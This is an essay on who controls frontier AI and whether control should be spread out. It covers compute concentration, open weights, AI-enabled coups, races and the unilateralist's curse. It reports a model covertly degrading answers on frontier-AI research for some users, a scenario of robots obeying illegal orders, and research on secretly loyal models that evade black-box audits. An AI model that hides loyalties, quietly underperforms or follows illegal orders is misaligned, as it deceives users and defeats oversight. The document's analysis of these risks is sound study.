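# The case for and against decentralising control of frontier AI models, data centres and open-weight research

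## What does it mean to decentralise control of AI, and how concentrated is it now?

Decentralising control of artificial intelligence (AI) means spreading the power to build, stop, change, observe or copy AI systems among independent parties. The term covers several different proposals. Some people want developers to publish their models for anyone to download. Others want governments outside the United States and China to build their own data centres, or want public money to pay for research that only large companies can now afford. Supporters share a concern about frontier models, the general-purpose systems that are among the most capable available at the time, because a handful of companies in two countries build nearly all of them. Opponents answer that wider access would include people who would misuse the models, and that nobody can recall a model after its release.

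In April 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the Sovereign AI Index, which it updated in August. The index counts government projects that pursue AI sovereignty, which is a state's ability to decide which AI it uses, on what terms and under whose law. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* reports that the United States and China have 90% of the computing power (compute, for short) needed to develop and deploy frontier AI, and that companies in those two countries developed virtually all of the top-ranked models.

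The compute figure is older than the index. CNAS takes it from data published in June 2025 by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes the underlying dataset, which covers 500 machines from 2019 to 2025. The United States has about 75% of their total performance and China 15%. The 90% is therefore the sum of two countries' shares in a sample of large machines, and it is now more than a year old. It also combines organisations with very different kinds of power. The owner of a data centre, the developer who rents space in it and the government that regulates both all count as "the United States". Looking at each part of an AI system separately helps show who can do what.

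### From chips to research knowledge

Chips, the processors that do enormous amounts of arithmetic in parallel, are the bottom layer and the most concentrated one. Nvidia, an American company, dominates their design. By the end of 2025 its products made up about half of the AI chips sold and over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, whoever designed them. Three firms, two of them South Korean, make most of the fast memory that goes into each chip. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines, which TSMC and the memory makers rely on. Most of these bottlenecks are outside both leading countries. China can partly avoid them because Huawei, which lost access to TSMC under American export controls, uses a separate manufacturing chain.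 Huawei accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

Companies install these chips by the tens of thousands in data centres. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Owners and users are often different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from cloud companies, including Google, which competes with both. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million, all with wide error bars.

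China's position looks weaker on this measure than its 15% share suggests. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That would put China's total at about 2 million, not far above OpenAI's alone. The comparison is rough because the smuggling estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Training uses compute to adjust a model's weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers, until the model performs well. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI*, last updated on 5 November 2026, gives a higher rate of 3.5 a year for cost, and five a year for compute. Using Epoch's data up to July 2026,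 Poleg's *The price of the frontier* finds that the most expensive known training run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. That tenfold rise over a little more than three years means the cost only about doubled each year. This may be lower than Epoch's rate of 3.5 because Epoch has cost estimates for only some models, and the most expensive recent runs could be missing.

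Developing a model costs much more than its final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and only about a tenth of it on the final runs of the models it released. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. The pattern was similar at two much smaller Chinese developers, where final runs took 23% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12% of Z.ai's $216 million. Spending by the largest developers has since risen sharply. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

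Latecomers may not have to pay for all of that exploration. They can read the leaders' papers, pick up rumours, or train on a leading model's answers (distillation). Anthropic says MiniMax drew over 13 million exchanges from its model Claude for this purpose. MiniMax did spend a larger share of its budget on final runs than OpenAI, but Z.ai did not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle how much cheaper it is to follow than to lead.

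What training leaves behind is a file of weights, and whoever holds the file and has suitable hardware can run the model. Developers treat that file in three ways:

- The developer of a **closed model** keeps the weights and lets others use the model through a service that the developer can monitor or withdraw.
- The developer of an **open-weight model** publishes the weights for anyone to download, usually without the training data or training code.
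- The developer of a **fully open model** publishes the weights, the training data, the training code and the documentation, so that outsiders can study how the model came about and, if they can afford it, repeat the work.

Much of the industry says "open source" for the second and third alike, which hides how much the second leaves out.

Access to weights is much less concentrated than the ability to produce them. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), though the lag in cyber capabilities was six to seven months in October. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. The models that governments train from scratch are mostly much smaller. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of them have fewer than 70 billion parameters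 (another word for weights), while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion.

Most people use AI through a service and never handle the weights themselves. The provider runs the trained model for them (engineers call this inference) and delivers the results through an app or an application programming interface (API), which connects the model to other software. A commonly cited figure is that three providers account for 88% of API use by American enterprises. One source that cites it is the World Economic Forum article *Open-weight AI* (2026), whose author works for Reflection, a developer of open-weight models, and so has an interest in making closed models look risky.

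The number comes from *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, which Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) wrote for Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. In November 2025 they asked 495 decision-makers at American companies what share of their AI work ran on each model. They weighted the answers by company size and checked the result against public accounts. Anthropic had 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Open-weight models had 11%, and Chinese ones 1%.

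The text calls this "usage", but the method note describes it as approximate dollars spent, which gives cheap models little weight. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) cites researchers at MIT and Georgia Tech who found that closed models take about 80% of usage but 96% of revenue. Tully and colleagues also note that Chinese open-weight models are spreading quickly among start-ups and independent developers, whom the survey's enterprise sample would mostly miss. The 88% is therefore a fair estimate of where large American companies spent their money a year ago, but a poor guide to which models the rest of the world uses.

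Research knowledge, or knowing which methods work and at what scale, is the hardest layer to measure. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), from an investment firm, reports that the largest developers publish less of their best work. This is thin evidence, but it is consistent with the gap between public and private funding. The American government put about $20.4 billion into AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, while private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 alone, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A university that cannot afford the experiments must wait for others to publish the results.

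### Five powers and three kinds of concentration

Control of a frontier AI model consists of at least five powers. To **build** is to train a new frontier model, which takes chips, money and know-how. To **stop** is to switch a model off or cut off a particular user's access. To **change** is to alter how the model behaves, by replacing it with a new version or by fine-tuning it (training it further). To **observe** is to see what people ask of the model and what it does for them, or to look at its inner workings. To **copy** is to make another working instance that the original developer does not run.

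One company rarely holds all five powers. Anthropic builds its own models, but its cloud suppliers own most of the machines, and in June 2026 an order from the American government led it to withdraw two of its models worldwide. A provider can also do damage by changing a service without withdrawing it. Brookings reports that hundreds of applications faced costly migrations when OpenAI changed the interface through which other software reached GPT-3.5. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains the powers to stop and observe using two ideas from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. A state at the hub of a network can cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect") or watch the traffic that passes through (the "panopticon effect"). A closed model puts its provider, and potentially the provider's government, at such a hub. Copying, unlike the other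 four powers, is irreversible, because a developer cannot get its weights back after publishing them.

The forum essay *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* separates concentration of development (few organisations make the leading models), service provision (few companies host them) and control (few people decide what the systems actually do). Someone who calls AI highly concentrated because a few firms make the models can be right, and so can someone who calls it decentralised because very many users direct them. The essay judged that development was becoming concentrated and service provision was probably consolidating, while control remained fairly diffuse.

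A commenter objected that users' control depends on whoever dominates development or hosting, since either can cut everyone else off, and so lasts only as long as the host permits. The author replied that Amazon has the final say over the servers it rents out, but lets customers run what they like because it depends on their payments. The author added that contracts or laws could bind a host more tightly.

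That reply works for the everyday direction of AI, where a provider that meddled with its customers' tasks would soon lose them. It is much weaker for the power to stop it. A provider's wish to keep customers doesn't protect them when a government gives the order to stop, as in June 2026, and the author concedes that a state could always pass a law to nationalise AI. Users can therefore have wide discretion over what a model does but no say in whether it remains available.

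### One university, three arrangements

Suppose a university in Kenya wants an AI model for its researchers. At first it subscribes to a closed American model. Later it downloads a Chinese open-weight model and runs it on servers rented from a foreign cloud company. Finally it buys servers and runs the same model on campus.

| Power | American closed model | Chinese open-weight model, rented servers | Same model, own servers |
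|---|---|---|---|
| Build | American developer | Chinese developer | Chinese developer |
| Stop | Developer, its cloud supplier, the US government | University, cloud company, the cloud company's government | University, Kenyan authorities |
| Change | Developer; the university only within the limits of the service | University | University |
| Observe | Developer sees the use and the inner workings; the university sees only its own questions and answers | University; the cloud company too, if it can inspect the machines | University |
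| Copy | Developer | Anyone with the weights | Anyone with the weights |

Downloading the model gives the university the power to change and copy it. It also weakens others' power to stop the university using it, because a university that loses one cloud company can take its file to another, whereas a customer of a closed model has no file to move. Moonshot or Alibaba could not disable the university's copy. They could decline to publish the next version, or the Chinese government could forbid its release, and the university would be left with an ageing model. If the university then buys its own servers, it no longer depends on a cloud company or that company's government. The power to build the model stays abroad whether the university rents servers or buys them.

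The last step is expensive. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes when stored in a four-bit format. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the university would need 18 of them just to hold the weights. At the 2022 price of $34,000 that Epoch AI gives for the chip, they would cost about $610,000, and the university would also have to pay for the rest of the servers, electricity and maintenance staff. The University of Cape Town, which is setting up shared computing for African researchers, has a grant of about $4.2 million and hopes to serve some 100 users in the first year, according to CNAS. A 70-billion-parameter model in the same format would need only 35 gigabytes and fit on a single chip. The Kenyan university could easily afford that if it accepted a weaker model, but it would still depend on Nvidia's designs and TSMC's factories for a replacement when the chip failed.

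## What could go wrong if a few people control the strongest AI?

The most serious worry about concentrated control of AI is that a small group could use it to seize a state and keep power. A few companies might also decide who can do research with the best models, raise their prices, or make a mistake that reaches all their users at once. Some of these lesser problems have already occurred on a small scale. No one has yet used AI to seize power, so the case for fearing that rests on reasoning about systems more capable than those of 2026.

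### Why rulers need other people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar set out the political argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. They point out that even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running. Any of these people can refuse, strike or expose what is going on. Mature democracies rarely suffer military coups because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same.

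Suppose AI outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, hacking, strategy and persuasion, and can also control robots that do the work of soldiers and labourers. A leader could then use it to replace the people whose cooperation a coup would otherwise require. The coup would not require a fully automated army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. Afterwards, the new ruler could also replace the supporters who had helped, and strikes would put little pressure on a government that no longer needed workers.

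One of the paper's three risk factors is AI that is openly loyal to the leader of an institution, putting that person's orders above the law and everyone else's wishes. This can happen without a plot. In one of the paper's scenarios, officials rush robot soldiers into service during an international crisis and train them to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. When the two conflict, some of the robots follow an illegal order.

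Another risk is hidden loyalty, where a system appears to serve its owner or the public but works for somebody else. The main concern is the head of an AI company, because AI increasingly helps to build AI. That person could tell an AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to them, and those models could do the same to their successors. An army might eventually buy one of these models, but its tests would come long after the loyalty was introduced.

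The remaining factor is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. This can arise when one developer pulls far ahead of the others, when a government merges them all into a single project, or when a few executives at a developer keep the unrestricted models for themselves. They could use such models to break into military systems or design weapons nobody else knew about. Exclusive access also makes hidden loyalties easier to plant, because nobody outside has the skill to find them.

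All this depends on AI far beyond anything that existed when this argument was written in April 2025. One step, in which developers delegate work to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), has since become visible. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gathers what developers disclose about it. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. It described 26% of its AI research and development as led by its model Claude, up from under 1% in February. Its monitoring software flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week, and staff read about 50 of them. Humans still decide whether to train or release a model.

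These figures measure work, and the company still has human employees who can object or resign. A research laboratory is also very different from an army. But the hidden loyalties scenario requires a company in which an executive can direct a large research effort that hardly any other human sees, and that condition is closer to being met than it was in 2025.

### Which of these dangers would more developers reduce?

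Having several developers helps most against exclusive access, where only a few people can use the strongest AI. A mild version of this already exists. In June 2026 Anthropic released the same model as Claude Fable 5 for the public and as Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed, for a small number of vetted partners. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos 5 scored 88% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical computing tasks. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, with its filters passing about a fifth of the runs to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The gap is much wider in hacking, where Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8.

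Anthropic had an obvious reason to keep such a capable hacking tool from the public. Still, if a rival had an equally good model, Anthropic and its chosen partners would not be the only people with one.

Someone who accepts the whole argument about coups can still oppose open-weight releases. The purpose is to have several holders who can check one another, and they can do that without putting the weights on the internet. Forethought recommends sharing different capabilities to different degrees. Strategic advice should normally go to the public, hacking tools should go first to the people who secure critical systems, and the ability to automate AI research should go to a developer's employees and auditors. Several government bodies should oversee military research.

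Having more developers gives only limited protection against hidden loyalties in AI models. It helps because a hidden loyalty exists only where somebody has managed to plant it, so the same one is unlikely to be in every company's models. A government could give one task to models from three companies and look for discrepancies. The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* makes this case, but concedes that its main weakness is that cross-checking fails if one company pulls well ahead of the others. The essay considers such a lead more likely than not. Counting suppliers can also overstate the protection, since five arms manufacturers do not provide five independent checks if they all design their weapons with the same company's AI.

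Oversight inside the developer looks more promising, and there is experimental evidence on it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models of three sizes that researchers trained to serve a particular party. Auditors who could only question the models usually missed the loyalty. They did better when they knew whom the model served, but still not well. Checks of the training data reliably found the examples planted to create the loyalty. This suggests that one developer that opens its training data to auditors may be safer in this respect than ten that keep theirs closed. However, the auditors would have to answer to someone other than the chief executive, because senior executives are the most likely culprits.

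There is little evidence outside the laboratory of AI models favouring one person. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This shows that a widely used model can give one person's opinions special weight, but not that anyone intended it to. Observers also noticed the behaviour, so the case does not show that such a preference would survive scrutiny.

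Adding developers does little to prevent AI systems from being made openly loyal to a leader, because a president with the power to order obedient robots can buy them from five companies as easily as from one. The chain of command matters more. Forethought proposes that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that the systems should refuse illegal orders.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. The law review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes its instruction that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". This rule constrains ordinary users and mid-level employees, but it constrains the company's leaders less, because they can rewrite the document and their staff already make versions of the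 models without the usual refusals for testing.

Open weights could increase the danger of governments using AI for repression. A government that had downloaded a model could fine-tune it to obey, and no provider could cut off the government's access.

National AI programmes can spread power among countries while concentrating it within each one. If India trained its own frontier model, the world would have another independent source of advanced AI, and American companies and officials would have less power over Indian users. But inside India, one ministry might control the only frontier model that the army, the police and the tax office were allowed to use.

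Forethought advises against centralising US frontier AI development in a single project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. No outside body would know enough to audit the project. Without competitors, it would have little commercial reason to share its best models. Every agency would depend on one supplier, so a hidden loyalty or security flaw in that supplier's systems would affect them all at once. Forethought accepts that centralising could improve security and reduce racing between developers. It also suggests supporting frontier development in several countries. That is consistent with its advice against centralising only if each country keeps some division of power at home, for instance by letting several organisations sell access to a centrally trained model and by giving legislators and courts a part in overseeing it.

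### Who decides who may work at the frontier?

Concentrated control can do harm even without a coup. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. But he thinks AI is becoming a basic resource, like railways or electricity, and that a handful of companies now decide who can work with the best systems and what research to permit. The leaders of these companies may be thoughtful people, he writes, but "good intentions are not a governance system". Universities produced many of the breakthroughs behind these systems but can hardly get access to them. He expects safety to suffer too, because medicine and aviation became safer when many people could look for mistakes.

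Asawa and Gonzalez argue in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* that the companies that know most about the dangers of frontier models have a conflict of interest, because they also stand to gain from rules that keep competitors out. Policymakers have few neutral experts to consult, since most people who understand how to train such models work for these companies. Asawa and Gonzalez contrast this with nuclear weapons. Governments kept the designs secret, but enough independent scientists understood the physics to warn the public and argue with officials.

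Both essays refer to a dispute that began when Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic said in a paragraph of the 319-page system card that Fable 5 would answer requests for help with developing frontier language models less well than it could, without any sign to the user. Such requests included designing AI chips or building the infrastructure for large training runs. Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduced the original wording on his blog. Anthropic listed three ways to weaken the answers: altering the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity while it ran, and a light form of fine-tuning. The company expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. For sensitive questions about biology or hacking, Fable 5 instead openly handed the user to an older model.

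Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling", as Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Anthropic backed down late the next evening, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

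Anthropic's own account confirms the main facts. The company revised the system card on 11 June and noted the change at the front. A later section describes the original measure as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" and refers to the launched version, so Anthropic had actually implemented it. Under the new arrangement, Anthropic's apps pass a flagged request to Opus 4.8 and tell the user. Outside software that calls the model gets a refusal with a reason.

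In a statement quoted in a second post by Willison (2026), Anthropic also explained why it had hidden the filter. Users can probe a visible filter for weaknesses, so the company has to make it robust, which takes time. A hidden filter could be narrower and would catch fewer innocent requests. Anthropic called its decision "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

Anthropic gave up the secrecy but kept the restriction. In the revised system card, it says it feared speeding up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards, though it is uncertain how severe that risk is. Its terms of service already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude. Both safety reasons and commercial interests favoured the restriction, and outsiders could not tell how much each had influenced the decision.

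Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the nonprofit Fast.ai, proposed the opposite rule in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). He said the company with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else should have access to it. His rule would slow frontier progress more than Anthropic's does, at least until a follower caught up, because the leader drives that progress. But it would also give the developers Anthropic was worried about access to the best model.

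The episode shows that a company can decide on its own to make its model work worse for some customers without their knowledge. It does not show how much harm followed, because the 0.03% figure was a forecast, not a count of degraded answers. Public criticism changed the policy in less than two days, but only because Anthropic had disclosed what it was doing. Without that disclosure, researchers would have had to infer the practice from slightly worse answers.

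Competition gave those researchers some choice, but switching from Anthropic to its nearest rival, OpenAI, meant using a considerably weaker model for programming. In tests by the software company Cursor, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 72.9% on real programming tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 64.3%. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, another coding benchmark, the scores were 29.3% and 5.7%.

A company's conflict of interest is a reason to check its claims about danger, but it doesn't justify dismissing them. The British government's AI Security Institute did some of this checking when it tested the hacking abilities of Mythos 5 and the strength of its safeguards. Asawa and Gonzalez object that the developers still decide which outsiders get access, what they may examine and how much they can publish.

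Konwinski's favourite precedent, the internet, is less convincing. Its designers could give away the protocols because these cost little to copy and gave nobody a new weapon. Konwinski estimates that a new frontier model costs billions of dollars, and he takes its dangers seriously. Both essays end by calling for well-funded research institutions outside the companies, rather than demanding that developers publish their weights. Asawa and Gonzalez argue that releasing a weak model would not change who holds power, and that nobody could enforce the safeguards on a strong open one.

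### Prices, faults and policy changes

Frontier AI has some features of a natural monopoly, an industry that one large supplier can serve more cheaply than several small ones. Developing a model is expensive, but serving each extra customer costs little. OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. At that development cost, a developer with 50 million paying customers must recover $100 from each to break even, on top of the cost of serving them. A rival with the same development cost but only 5 million customers must recover $1,000 from each. The rival cannot match the leader's price without losing money, and if it leaves the market, the leader can charge more.

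Evidence that anyone has yet used such power is harder to find. The squared market shares of the three leading providers in the Menlo Ventures survey add up to 2,770 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration. The American government's 2023 merger guidelines classify markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

A high score suggests a risk of overcharging but doesn't prove it. Models age within months, so the leader has to keep spending F on new ones, and rivals keep getting chances to overtake it. Open-weight models, which any hosting company can sell, are close enough behind to be a substitute for many customers. Buyers who need the best model are the most exposed to a price rise.

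The reliability argument rests more on past events. Asawa and Gonzalez warn that a few companies are becoming single points of failure for the software that others build on their models. The day after Fable 5's release, a writer at Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?", and its biology filter sent the question to a weaker model. Goldman reports that earlier in 2026 Anthropic had quietly changed its programming tool, Claude Code, and developers complained that it had become worse. The migrations that followed OpenAI's change to its GPT-3.5 interface are an older example. None of these was a catastrophe, but each time one company's decision affected many customers who had no say in it.

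The same central control makes repairs quick. The protein question got a normal answer a day later. When thousands of organisations run their own copies of a model, one organisation's mistake stays local, but each has to install every fix itself, and some never will.

A second AI provider protects a customer from outages only to the extent that the two providers fail independently. Suppose each is unavailable for 1% of the year, or about 88 hours. If their failures are unrelated, both will be down together for 0.01% of the year, which is less than an hour. But OpenAI and Anthropic both depend on rented hardware. If half of each provider's downtime came from a cloud company that both used, the customer would lose both for about 44 hours a year, half as long as with a single provider.

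## Are we safer with one developer, a few or many?

A second developer offers some protection if the first abuses its power. But it is also another organisation that could make a disastrous mistake, and each developer now has a rival to stay ahead of. Whether the protection is worth the extra risk depends on how likely each kind of failure is, which nobody knows well. Researchers have studied the question by comparing scenarios and building simple mathematical models.

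### Merging the Western projects

Much of this debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most capable humans at every kind of intellectual work. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), which they describe as a rough research note, considers whether the West should have a single project to build AGI. Creating a single project would mean merging the American developers or closing all but the leader.

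Merging American AI companies into one project would remove the rivalry that tempts them to rush and neglect safety. The gain might be modest, because regulation could also restrain separate companies, and teams inside one project might still compete. Rivalry also helps safety in some ways, since companies look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

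The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the West's chips could lengthen the American lead, which would give the project time to slow down once its systems became dangerous. But China might pool its own chips in response, and bureaucracy might slow the project enough to cancel the gain. A government that had merged its industry to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause.

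Forethought is more confident that a single project would concentrate power. It argues that one project would work more closely with the government than any of several could, because several would have to share the president's attention. Legal checks and a duty to sell access widely would protect the public less reliably than competition does, because a powerful project might persuade the government to drop them.

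Merging developers into a single project could strengthen or weaken information security. One project has fewer systems to defend and can call on the government's best protection. But it is also a more tempting target, and China might start attacking it earlier, before the defences were ready. A single project with 1,000 staff also gives a foreign intelligence service more people to bribe than three companies with 100 each.

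Some critics argue that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them, because a thief needs to steal a frontier model's weights only once and can target the most careless company. If three independent attempts, one on each project, each have a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one theft is 27%. Hadshar and Davidson answer that each project needs only enough security to defeat the attackers it faces, even if that is less than a single project would have. They expect that the American government could provide this for perhaps two to five projects. If protection cut the chance of success to 1% per project, the combined risk for three projects would be about 3%.

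That answer depends on security that companies did not have in 2025. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a five-level security scale whose top level would stop the highest-priority operations of well-resourced states. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three. Securing even three developers would take the government a lot of work, and it could hardly do the same for thirty.

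Forethought finds it very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad. Its best guess is that centralising would be bad, because the concentration of power would outweigh uncertain gains in safety and security. The authors put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend) below 10%, lower than many of their colleagues do. A reader who puts this risk at 50% could accept most of their analysis and still prefer a single project, if it would be more careful. The authors also think that how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects.

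Some advocates of merging say that it will happen anyway, so the government should start designing a good version now. Forethought doubts that merging is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but there is room for two as long as total revenue is more than double the cost of developing a model. A government that feared one developer would get too far ahead could make it sell cheap access to models close to its best. It could also require that developer to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) as its best model.

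### When one optimist is enough

When there are several developers, one of them can make a harmful decision that most of them oppose. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe how this happens even when everyone means well. Each member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, and each relies on their own estimate of its value. If the step is harmful, whoever takes it will have badly overestimated its value. In 1859, for example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, released some because he thought a few would do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

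In the mathematical version, the true value of the step is V*, and each of N agents estimates it as V* plus a random error. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, an agent wrongly judges a harmful step to be worthwhile with probability p = 1 − F(−V*). The chance that at least one of the N makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose V* is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent then wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one does so is 50% with four agents and 58% with five.

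Suppose five developers could each publish the weights of a model that could help someone design a pathogen. The one least worried about the danger would in effect decide for all of them, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If each had a 16% chance of wrongly deciding to publish, and their errors were independent, the chance of a wrong release would be 58%. Leaving only one developer would cut that to 16%, but keeping all five and requiring a majority vote would cut it to about 3%, because at least three would have to make the same mistake. The curse is therefore a stronger argument for joint decisions on irreversible steps than for monopoly.

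Voting requires everyone to accept the result. Bostrom and colleagues point to American microbiologists who agreed in 1974 to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and who did so until the Asilomar conference the following year. Agents who cannot communicate can still allow for the unilateralist's curse by demanding stronger evidence before they act. In one of the paper's examples, a lone agent should act if it estimates the action's value to be above 0, but each of four agents should act only if its estimate is above 1.

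The curse also works in reverse when a plan needs everyone's agreement. A pause in AI development that every developer must join will fail if just one underestimates its value. More developers can therefore mean more reckless releases and fewer successful pauses.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from people who defied the majority. Most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues, for example, would presumably have opposed his leaking the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. A later reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, emphasises this concession. The original paper suggests that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so hostile to dissent that they benefited from a push towards acting alone. Neither side has counted how often acting alone helped or did harm. For frontier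 AI, the historical record is least useful for decisions where a mistake would be permanent, such as publishing a model's weights.

### How rivals wear down caution

The curse can arise without rivalry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models developers who also want to win.

Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by cutting precautions.

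The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Each extra win is worth s × e to the team, the difference between succeeding itself and a rival succeeding. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and those wins are now riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain equals the loss at s = µ/(en), and teams choose full safety if that figure exceeds 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety.

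If every developer can see the others' capabilities, the leader only has to consider its lead over the runner-up, Δ. It can take precautions of up to Δ/e. If it took more, the runner-up would do better to cut its own precautions and overtake it. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.1, the leader takes only a tenth of full precautions and has a 90% chance of causing a disaster.

In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams take larger risks to make up for it. Putting µ = 2 and e = 1 into the paper's formulas gives these risks of disaster:

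| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually increases the risk, but it can reduce it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams gamble in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

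The finding that knowing rivals' capabilities makes a race more dangerous has held up less well. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the assumption that the highest score always wins and lets luck affect the outcome. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much a small lead improves a state's chances. Learning about a rival can reveal a close race, which makes both sides cut corners, or a wide gap, which makes them compete less. The paper finds that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. A government that wants developers to disclose their progress therefore need not assume that disclosure will make them reckless.

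The 2013 model is also of little use for judging the risks of monopoly. In it, a lone team has nobody to beat, so it takes full precautions and its risk is zero. The model leaves out honest mistakes and abuse of power, two of the main reasons to worry about having only one developer.

Later work supports the claim that competition affects caution. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were losing a simulated race were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and that participants also responded to what their opponent had just done. The participants were playing a game and, unlike companies, had no lawyers and no reputation to protect. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing an industry's fixed resources among more developers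 shifts development towards speed.

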